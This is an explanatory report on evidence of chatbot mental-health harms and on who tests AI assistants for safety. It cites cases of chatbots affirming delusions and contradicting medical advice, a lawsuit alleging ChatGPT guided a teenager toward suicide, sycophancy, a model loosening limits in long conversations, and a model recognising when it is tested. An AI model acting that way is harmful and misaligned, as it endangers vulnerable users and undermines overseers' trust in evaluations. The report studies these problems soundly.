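| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the people flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of a million users are in crisis. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 900 people. More than half of those flagged would not be in crisis, and the system would miss 100 people who were.

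A perfect count still wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because in any group of 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in a given week even if chatbots didn't exist. The attachment figure comes closer to measuring a behavioural harm, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it.

The number of users in crisis is also a poor measure of how ChatGPT responds to them, and its responses can change quickly. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%, though the clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

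### Daily use and depression

Mental health surveys can record income and ethnicity, which company logs lack. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 20,847 volunteers in online survey panels gave in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI daily. Of these, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else.

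Daily AI users averaged about one point higher than people who never used AI on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and where they lived. Adjusting for social media use made no difference. When Perlis and colleagues separated types of use, personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

The association was clearest in middle age. Among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 54% higher odds of at least moderate depression, compared with 32% higher odds among those aged 25 to 44. There was no significant association among adults under 25 or over 64. (The paper's abstract describes the association as strongest among younger users, which doesn't match these results.)

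Perlis and colleagues tested whether the association varied with age and gender but did not test whether it varied with income or ethnicity. Their sample included 520 Black daily users and 338 daily users with household incomes under $25,000, enough for at least a rough comparison.

### Which came first

Depression may lead people to use AI more, rather than AI use making them depressed. The survey answers fit this explanation, called reverse causation, equally well. Of the respondents with at least moderate depressive symptoms, 12.5% used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the others. Someone who feels too low to phone a friend might talk to a chatbot instead, which could account for the whole difference and explain why only personal use was associated with depression.

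Psychiatrists face the same difficulty with individual patients. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Sarma describes a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom in the same way, or it could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

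The Chinese study *Beyond Frequency* suggests caution about small associations. University students who used AI more often were no more depressed than others after adjustment. Students who used it for company had slightly more symptoms, but the difference was larger for those who used it for writing help or programming. Debugging code seems unlikely to do more emotional harm than confiding in a chatbot, so differences between the students who chose each use probably explain some of these results.

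### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help researchers learn which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later tended to report more emotional isolation, but this result relied on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

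Lonely people could be turning to chatbots and becoming lonelier as a result. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The broader measure is also more stable, so it is more trustworthy in one respect but may be slower to show a small change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still using it intensively had lower well-being. The link was very small. A user who started one standard deviation above average in intensity ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued use.

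Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to users spending less time with other people in person. But they measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which of these changed first, or whether something else affected all three. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the follow-up survey.

These two studies make it more plausible that companion use adds to loneliness, but their results are correlational, as is the link between time spent and worse outcomes in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI.

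### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Questionnaires may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The participants were recruited through a newsletter for interns and an online research platform, and all used chatbots at least weekly, so this share doesn't apply to young adults in general.

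On average, even the 74 disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent, they typically gave the lowest possible answer, and only five used chatbots for companionship. They mostly described passing homework, decisions and everyday questions to a chatbot until they felt their own abilities slipping, which is closer to over-reliance than to emotional dependence. The four-week trial used two of the same questionnaires, so it may have missed this kind of dependence.

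People who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but the two groups' sessions didn't differ significantly in length. Reminders to take a break after a long session might therefore do little for someone who asks 30 short questions a day.

The two groups also didn't differ significantly in age, gender, ethnicity or education. This is weak evidence that dependence is equally common across ethnic groups, since only 43 participants were Black and 46 were Hispanic. The study didn't report income.

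### Psychiatric records

Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee searched psychiatric patients' notes for mentions of chatbots, then read the notes to identify people whom chatbot use might have harmed. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the Danish search. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tennessee search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

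| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Harm the researchers looked for | Any worsening of mental illness | Worsening psychosis |
| Patients possibly harmed | 38 | 28 |
| Median age of those patients | 28 | 27.5 |
| Share who were female | 39% | 32% |

In Denmark, 11 of the 38 patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Smaller numbers had mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing their loneliness.

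The patients in the Danish cases were young, but so were the region's psychiatric patients as a whole, whose median age was 27. The search therefore provides no evidence that younger patients are at greater risk. Women made up 39% of the cases and 52% of all patients, but with only 38 cases the difference could be due to chance.

At Vanderbilt, eight of the 28 patients had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. First episodes were much less common among patients whose notes mentioned chatbots without describing harm (3 of 17) and among those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use (8 of 28). Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life, including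 chatbot use, when psychosis is new and they are looking for a cause.

Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. Most patients had taken psychiatric medication before. Chatbots may therefore worsen illness more often than they start it, although these categories have not yet been clinically validated.

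The Vanderbilt cases amount to 0.013% of patients, which Bergson and colleagues say fits OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania. The figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis in a single week, whatever the cause. Vanderbilt counted, over more than three years, psychiatric patients whose notes linked worsening psychosis to a chatbot.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in a first psychotic episode who improved little on medication and began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed substance use. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Both patients had other causes for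 their illness, so the chatbot at most contributed to it.

### Lawsuits

Lawsuits involve some of the most severe alleged harms. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that the family of a teenager who died alleges ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and the other three described delusions or breakdowns.

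The alleged victims in these early suits were between 14 and 48 years old and included users of general assistants as well as companion apps. Eight of the nine were male. That resembles the clinical cases, but men are more likely than women to die by suicide in most countries, regardless of chatbot use. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' side. Plaintiffs select the messages that support their claims, and the companies dispute that their products were to blame.

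Nine cases can't show which groups face the highest risk. Plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to choose cases with a sympathetic victim, a severe injury and a long written record.

### Who gets counted

Hospital records show a chatbot's harm only if the person sees a psychiatrist and mentions the chatbot, and the psychiatrist writes it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots seriously harm 100 insured people and 100 uninsured people. If 60 of the insured and 20 of the uninsured see a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists note the chatbot in a quarter of cases, the records will contain 15 insured patients and five uninsured ones. The harm would look three times as common among the insured, although equal numbers were harmed in both groups.

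Harm leads to a lawsuit only if somebody finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and persuades a lawyer to take the case. Parents may search a teenager's phone after he dies, but there may be nobody to do this for a man who lived alone. News coverage strengthens this selection effect, since families and doctors who have read about one case are more likely to recognise another. Aarhus University says that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in Danish cases, and that many more cases probably go undetected.

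This selection particularly affects the data on ethnicity and income. At Vanderbilt, 21 of the 28 patients were White, four were Black, two were Asian and one was Hispanic. These figures depend on who lives near Vanderbilt, who gets psychiatric care there and whose chatbot use doctors ask about, so they don't show that White people are at greater risk. The share of White patients was similar among those who had used chatbots harmlessly. The Danish search reported neither ethnicity nor income. Denmark's publicly funded health care should make cost less of a barrier, so a Danish study that reported income would be especially useful.

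### Illness and isolation compared with income and ethnicity

Selection also exaggerates the role of mental illness. All 28 Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic disorder because Bergson and colleagues searched only for people who did. Psychiatric files would not include someone whom a chatbot led into a ruinous business plan but who never became ill. Better evidence comes from comparisons within a single set of records, such as the higher share of first episodes at Vanderbilt and the rise in risk with vulnerability in Claude conversations. These comparisons have different weaknesses, but both suggest that people who are already unwell face more risk.

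The evidence on isolation is more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with little human contact. Among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Isolated people may therefore have both more to gain and more to lose from a chatbot, though neither result establishes cause.

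In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed discussions in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posters thought people who were isolated, had mental-health problems or lacked supportive friends were most likely to become dependent on flattery. Some posters in similar circumstances said they sought out affirming replies because these helped them. These opinions are limited evidence, because people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are hardly typical users and they were mostly guessing about others.

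There is much less evidence on income and ethnicity, because most of these researchers didn't record them or didn't test whether they mattered. Both could still affect risk through illness and isolation, even if equally ill people face the same danger whatever they earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot harms 10% of users who are seriously ill and 1% of the rest. If 200 of every 1,000 poorer users are seriously ill, compared with 100 of every 1,000 richer users, it will harm 28 poorer users and 19 richer ones. An analysis that adjusted for illness would find no effect of income, although poorer users would be about 50% more likely to be harmed.

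## Who tests assistants for safety

Paid raters judge an assistant's answers during training. Before its release, company staff, outside specialists and sometimes members of the public then try to make it behave badly so that the developer can fix the faults, a practice called red teaming. AI models now do much of this testing too. People who are already unwell seem to face more risk from assistants than others do, so if testers with different backgrounds notice different faults, it matters whether the testers include people who are unwell.

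### Raters and crowd workers

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports how the model did in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on crowd workers, whom the company hires through online platforms. These workers say which answers they prefer, evaluate safety and try to make the models behave badly. The paragraph doesn't give their number, age, ethnicity, income or experience with chatbots. The workers may still resemble ordinary users fairly well, since a large online workforce could easily include more people on low incomes than Anthropic's staff does.

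Some older papers gave more detail. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the roughly 40 raters who helped train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree and few were American.

In the same year, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) included a demographic table of the company's red team. The team consisted of 324 American crowd workers who attacked Anthropic's models, and about a third of them answered a survey. Roughly four in five respondents were White, and about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share. The table also covers gender, sexual orientation, disability and age, but not income. The work predates ChatGPT, so the table can't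 show whether any of the workers relied heavily on an assistant.

A table of workers also counts each person equally, but about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. If those 50 were mostly young men, for example, young men's ideas of what to try would have dominated the test, however balanced the full list looked.

### Company staff and outside experts

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 in-house. Its policy experts wrote scenarios and read the resulting conversations. The company's Safeguards team leads its work on how Claude responds to people who come to it for emotional support. Employees of an AI company probably use chatbots a great deal, but that alone wouldn't make them good stand-ins for users who confide in Claude. Someone who has Claude write code all day may never have talked to it about a divorce.

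Developers choose outside safety testers for their expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and international security. OpenAI acknowledged, more frankly than most developers have, that the group leaned towards English-speaking Western countries and people with a lot of higher education or industry experience. It said this had probably influenced which risks the group looked for and how they interpreted them.

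The outside experts on emotional distress are mostly clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress, responding with care and guiding people towards real-world support. Psychiatrists have met many more people in crisis than programmers have, but they mostly meet people who were able to reach a psychiatrist. Some users in distress turned to a chatbot because they couldn't reach one.

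Other outside testers work on different dangers. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. These figures measure the effort that went into the tests, but comparing the testers with heavy users would require knowing how much they had used assistants before.

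### Public contests and simulated users

Public events bring in many more people. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to break models from several companies, and the organisers made an effort to include community-college students. Online contests can be larger still, and one organiser told researchers that a single contest had produced more than two million chats, far too many to hire people to read. But contestants choose to enter, and they usually compete to get forbidden content out of a model. Such contests are a poor way to find flattery, because a contestant who is flattered has no reason to record it as a success.

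Simulated users are cheaper than human testers and don't get upset. For each test conversation, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages, responding to the model under test. Anthropic grades the whole conversation against a rubric for the kind of risk being tested. A new set of tests on influence operations used 16 scenarios to produce 160 conversations.

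Running each scenario a thousand times would make the results more precise but wouldn't add a new kind of user. If nobody on the policy team thinks of a widower who talks to Claude every night and sounds cheerful, no simulated user will behave like him. The simulated users in these tests also try to steer the model gradually towards a harmful outcome. This approach represents a criminal hiding a plan better than a lonely person openly seeking reassurance.

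Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, but if those effects grew, good results with simulated users would be weaker evidence of safety.

### What recent system cards report on behavioural harm

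Developers now test for some behavioural harms. OpenAI introduced two sets of tests with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. One checks for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers mental health. Language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, in several areas including emotional reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of the tests covering under-18 users, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

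OpenAI built these tests partly from difficult real conversations, and warns that the scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. When it reports the results for under-18s, it doesn't say whether any teenagers helped decide what an appropriate reply would be. Some may have helped without being mentioned, because developers have no general duty to list everyone they asked.

Anthropic's consumer service, claude.ai, is for adults only, and the child-safety results the company discusses for Fable 5.1 mostly concern sexual abuse, grooming and child marriage. A model could score perfectly on tests for these harms and still encourage a 15-year-old to stop seeing friends.

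The results also depend on where people use the model. In long child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time on its own and 100% of the time on claude.ai, where Anthropic gives it extra standing instructions. Those instructions also helped considerably in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Other companies that build products on the model can write their own instructions, so their users might get worse replies than the claude.ai figure suggests.

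Anthropic's reviewers noticed that, over a long conversation, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This weakness seems especially relevant to heavy users, who might see it when they talk to the model all evening, even though a tester who stops after five messages wouldn't.

Anthropic also tests for sycophancy. It reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone has to judge where kindness becomes flattery, and people used to harsh criticism may judge this differently from people used to praise.

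Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on child safety and mental health comparable to those of Opus 5. Readers can learn from this that the model got no worse on Anthropic's own tests, but not whether users would have chosen the same tests.

### The people who build red-teaming datasets

Many tests use ready-made datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. The researchers found candidates mainly by searching Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most downloaded or cited.

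All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. This is partly because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had published datasets on a site for developers. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. The study is therefore good evidence about academic dataset makers but much weaker evidence about testers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

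The interviewees tended to assess dangers to a generic user rather than to specific groups such as teenagers or older people. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages and the other three on longer conversations, although emotional dependence can hardly show up in a single message. None had worked on red teaming with specialists outside computer science.

Interviewees often used their own judgement to decide what counted as harm. One interviewee's team built a dataset about stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. People who reuse a dataset usually inherit such choices, so a harm that the first team left out can also be missing from later tests.

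Most of them trusted human judges more than automated ones, but only eight described using people to check results. One hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others asked students or colleagues. Most had no particular criteria for choosing judges. One described his judges as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English, and apparently saw this only as an advantage. Such a background may help judges spot bomb instructions, but it is less obviously helpful for judging whether a reply would mislead someone who left school at 16.

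Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also write that the perspectives of affected communities are "often absent or tokenized" in safety evaluation. They base this claim on their review of earlier research, including work by Delgado and colleagues on projects that consulted users or advocacy groups without giving them any power over decisions. The interviews are better evidence of absence than of tokenism, since dataset makers who had no particular users in mind weren't consulting them at all.

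### Red teamers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a closer view of everyday work inside companies. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work, ten of them at technology companies. The researchers found them through social media and then through participants' contacts, which can produce a sample of people who know each other.

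| | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 22 | 17 |
| Where they worked | Eight countries | China |
| Typical participant | PhD student in computer science | Red teamer or engineer at a technology company |
| Age | Not listed | 19 to 35 |
| Women | Not listed | 2 |
| Income or personal chatbot use | Not listed | Not listed |

These red teamers were close in age to the people who most often seek emotional support from chatbots, but they were all adults, nearly all men, and mostly technical staff or researchers. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

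Few of the testers Ren and colleagues questioned drew on research with users. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave answers ranging from people who easily believe misinformation to teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping site. One company recruited users as testers, but it picked especially aggressive ones to attack the system. A domain expert on a government project received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. That method can't catch a chatbot that tells a man he was right to cut off his brother, because none of those words are on the list.

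Eleven participants said testing started after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then a serious fault is expensive to fix. Late testing is a particular problem for sycophancy, because a fault that comes from training on people's approval may need more training to remove, and a company about to launch has good reason to prefer a smaller fix. One tester's boss also hinted that the defending team should be allowed to win.

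The testers also had little power. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. So a more representative panel wouldn't necessarily make products safer. An 18-year-old tester might notice that a chatbot discourages her from calling her friends, but the company might still ship it.

### Why the most exposed users are hard to recruit

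The most direct remedy would be to pay heavy users, teenagers and people in distress to test assistants. Developers have good reasons for rarely advertising for these testers.

Ren and colleagues found that red teamers suffered psychologically from reading and labelling disturbing material and that most of their companies offered no formal support. One participant said that women gradually took over testing AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. If healthy adults find this work hard, asking a suicidal person to hold conversations that may go badly wrong would be much worse.

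Consent is another difficulty, especially for teenagers, who normally need a parent's permission to take part in research. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because home is unbearable would have to explain this to the people they are avoiding. Most parents told Pew that they would object to such use, so a panel of teenagers with permission would tend to leave out some of those who could tell a developer the most. Adults who are dependent on a chatbot can legally consent for themselves, but paying them to spend more hours with it could worsen their dependence.

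These users are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, a company asking users at random would have to screen about 13,300 to find 20, or twice as many if half of those it found declined to take part. Searching its own records would be much faster, but few people would welcome being told by email that software had analysed their conversations and classified them, perhaps wrongly, as unusually attached to a chatbot.

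Testing for dependence also takes many hours, mostly because dependence takes time to develop. Twenty people using an assistant for an hour a day over four weeks would need 560 hours, more than seven times what Trajectory Labs spent on its cyber tests. Each new version could also behave differently. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks later. A four-week trial would fit into that gap only if the company had recruited everyone in advance and had a nearly finished model to give them.

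Researchers outside the companies may lose access to the models they test. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access to its models because the lab's red-teaming broke the terms of use. A university team testing how a chatbot treats suicidal users would have to send it messages that might get the team banned.

### Ways around the obstacles

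Real conversations, like those behind OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, are probably the best substitute developers have for recruiting heavy or distressed users as testers. Heavy users are more likely to appear in a collection of real conversations because they have more of them, and distressed users don't have to go through anything new.

The method has gaps, though. OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so someone or something must already have noticed the problem. Flattery that pleased the user and slipped past the company's checks would be missing. A test that replays a user's old messages also can't show what that user would have done after a better reply. A man who is told that he may owe his brother an apology might think it over, or he might close the window and try another chatbot. And the people whose conversations are used have no say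 in what counts as a good answer.

Some distressed people already help test assistants, and companies can plan for that. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a chatbot for psychological therapy. When a test user showed signs of distress, his team first offered to talk face to face and then arranged for a counsellor to follow up. He saw this as a duty, "because users are helping us test the system". Arranging this support was easier because the company already worked with counselling institutions. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could offer the same support to a panel of 50 testers, though hardly to every user.

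The same team found that experts can't fully replace users. The team brought in psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires for assessing people's mental state but didn't know how people would respond to them from a chatbot. Users found the questionnaires confusing or unsatisfying in that setting, and many were too impatient to finish them, so the team shortened them.

People without technical training can also test more effectively with help. Ren and colleagues cite work by Dominique and colleagues in which ready-made prompt templates improved the performance of non-expert red teamers. A template makes it easier for a retired bus driver, for example, to take part, but it also steers him towards faults that its author had already thought of. To find unexpected problems, it might be better to let him use the assistant as he normally would and then ask him what bothered him.

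Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend basing tests on how teenagers and older people use chatbots, and having these groups help define the harms. They also want evaluators to assess a conversation as it develops, not just at the end. They haven't tested whether these changes would catch more problems. But having vulnerable people help define the harms would avoid some of the risks of using them as red teamers, since a teenager can explain what a hurtful or clingy reply looks like without having to provoke one.

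## Whether different testers find different problems

Asking teenagers and heavy users to help define the harms will change the tests only if they judge replies differently from the people who define harms now. Several research teams have asked large, varied groups to judge chatbot material. Most of their safety studies concern offensive or dangerous content, and few cover flattery or dependence.

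### Which groups disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited Americans across age and ethnic groups to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained, and each had judged every conversation. Most rating projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

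*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so a majority vote among the White raters alone would have passed it.

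Such large gaps were not typical. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Ethnicity alone predicted little but mattered in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, though the study had only 24 East Asian raters. Age also mattered, but the paper's text contradicts one of its figure captions on whether older raters were stricter.

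Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences more generally in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Even people who asked nearly identical questions preferred different answers. The researchers also simulated a company choosing the favourite model of 100 Americans. An all-White group's choice suited the public as a whole better than a representative group's choice, but it suited non-White Americans worse.

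In the largest recent study, preferences between models varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person talked to two unnamed models at once and judged which was better. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when asked which was better overall. Ordinary users evidently have clear favourites but seldom see a difference in safety during a short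 chat.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, also tested income and education. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men and more educated people gave lower ones. Neither income nor ethnicity predicted ratings by itself, although 100 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The education result matters because many of the testers whose backgrounds are known have degrees, and they may see less harm than other users would.

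### Most disagreement is between individuals

Groups differ much less than individuals do. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight sets of ratings, including those from DICES and PRISM. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation in raters' overall strictness on average, and the region of the world a rater came from also explained about 5%. Two people who share traits that explain 5% of the variation typically differ in strictness only about 2.5% less than two people picked at random, because the typical difference is proportional to the square root of the remaining variation (√0.95 ≈ 0.975).

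Li and colleagues similarly found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

Developers therefore can't get varied opinions just by filling demographic quotas. But these averages can hide large differences over particular items, as with the lynching conversation. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four blocs by their answers to a worldwide values survey, and looked for items that only one bloc would probably judge unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets. For example, all five raters from one bloc objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from another did.

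Some of the items behind the 10% figure probably reflect chance, because Saakyan and colleagues accepted as few as three raters per bloc. The share fell to about 3% when they required stronger evidence. Only one of the eight datasets recorded raters' own view of their socio-economic status, so the analysis can't show which problems a panel of richer people would miss.

### Raters who contradict themselves

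Comparing groups makes sense only if people hold stable views about what they are rating. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often lack such views, and that some make up an answer because the task requires one. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

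Ghafouri and colleagues counted it as a contradiction when one person's ratings of two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. They also report that the typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on more than half of their pairs, but this figure counts a person with very few pairs as much as a person with many.

Adding raters corrects for rating errors only if the errors are random and cancel out. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The overall average is therefore 6.6 points below the more consistent half's average, and recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not close that gap. Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

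The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will rarely contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces better models. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so recruiting different groups wouldn't solve the inconsistency. A cheaper first step is to ask the same people some questions twice.

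Testers' inconsistency matters less when they are searching for faults than when they are voting. If one tester in a hundred reports that a chatbot discouraged her from phoning her mother, the developer can check by reading the conversation, even if she might have scored the chatbot differently on another day.

### Matching the population and covering heavy users

A panel that matches the population will contain few heavy users. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 4% of adults used chatbots almost constantly, so a matched panel of 100 would include about four of them. If a fault affected one in ten of these users and no one else, it would affect 0.4% of adults.

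If a fraction p of possible testers would run into a fault, the chance that at least one of n testers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%, for the matched panel and 1 − 0.9^100, or over 99.9%, for 100 near-constant users. A 95% chance of finding the fault would require about 750 people in the matched panel, but only 29 near-constant users.

The calculation also assumes that every affected tester notices the fault and reports it. Many won't if the fault is flattery, because they may enjoy it. The second row below shows what happens if only one in five affected testers reports it.

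| Chance that the panel finds the fault | 100 matched to the population | 50 matched, 50 near-constant users | 100 near-constant users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every affected tester reports it | 33% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| One in five affected testers reports it | 8% | 65% | 87% |

When testers report the problems they encounter, a mixed panel does nearly as well as a panel of heavy users, and it can also catch problems that affect only beginners.

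The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one tester's chance of meeting the fault doesn't depend on whether another has met it. Testers from the same online forum may use a chatbot in the same way. If 100 near-constant users were made up of ten groups of ten, and the people within each group would either all meet the fault or all miss it, the chance of finding it would fall to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

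Matching testers to the population is still the right method for estimating how common a fault is. Selecting people who use chatbots "almost constantly" is also a crude way to choose heavy users, since it includes people who write code with a chatbot all day. OpenAI found that emotional conversations were concentrated in a small minority of its heaviest voice users. Recruiting people who already confide in a chatbot would be a better way to test for emotional dependence.

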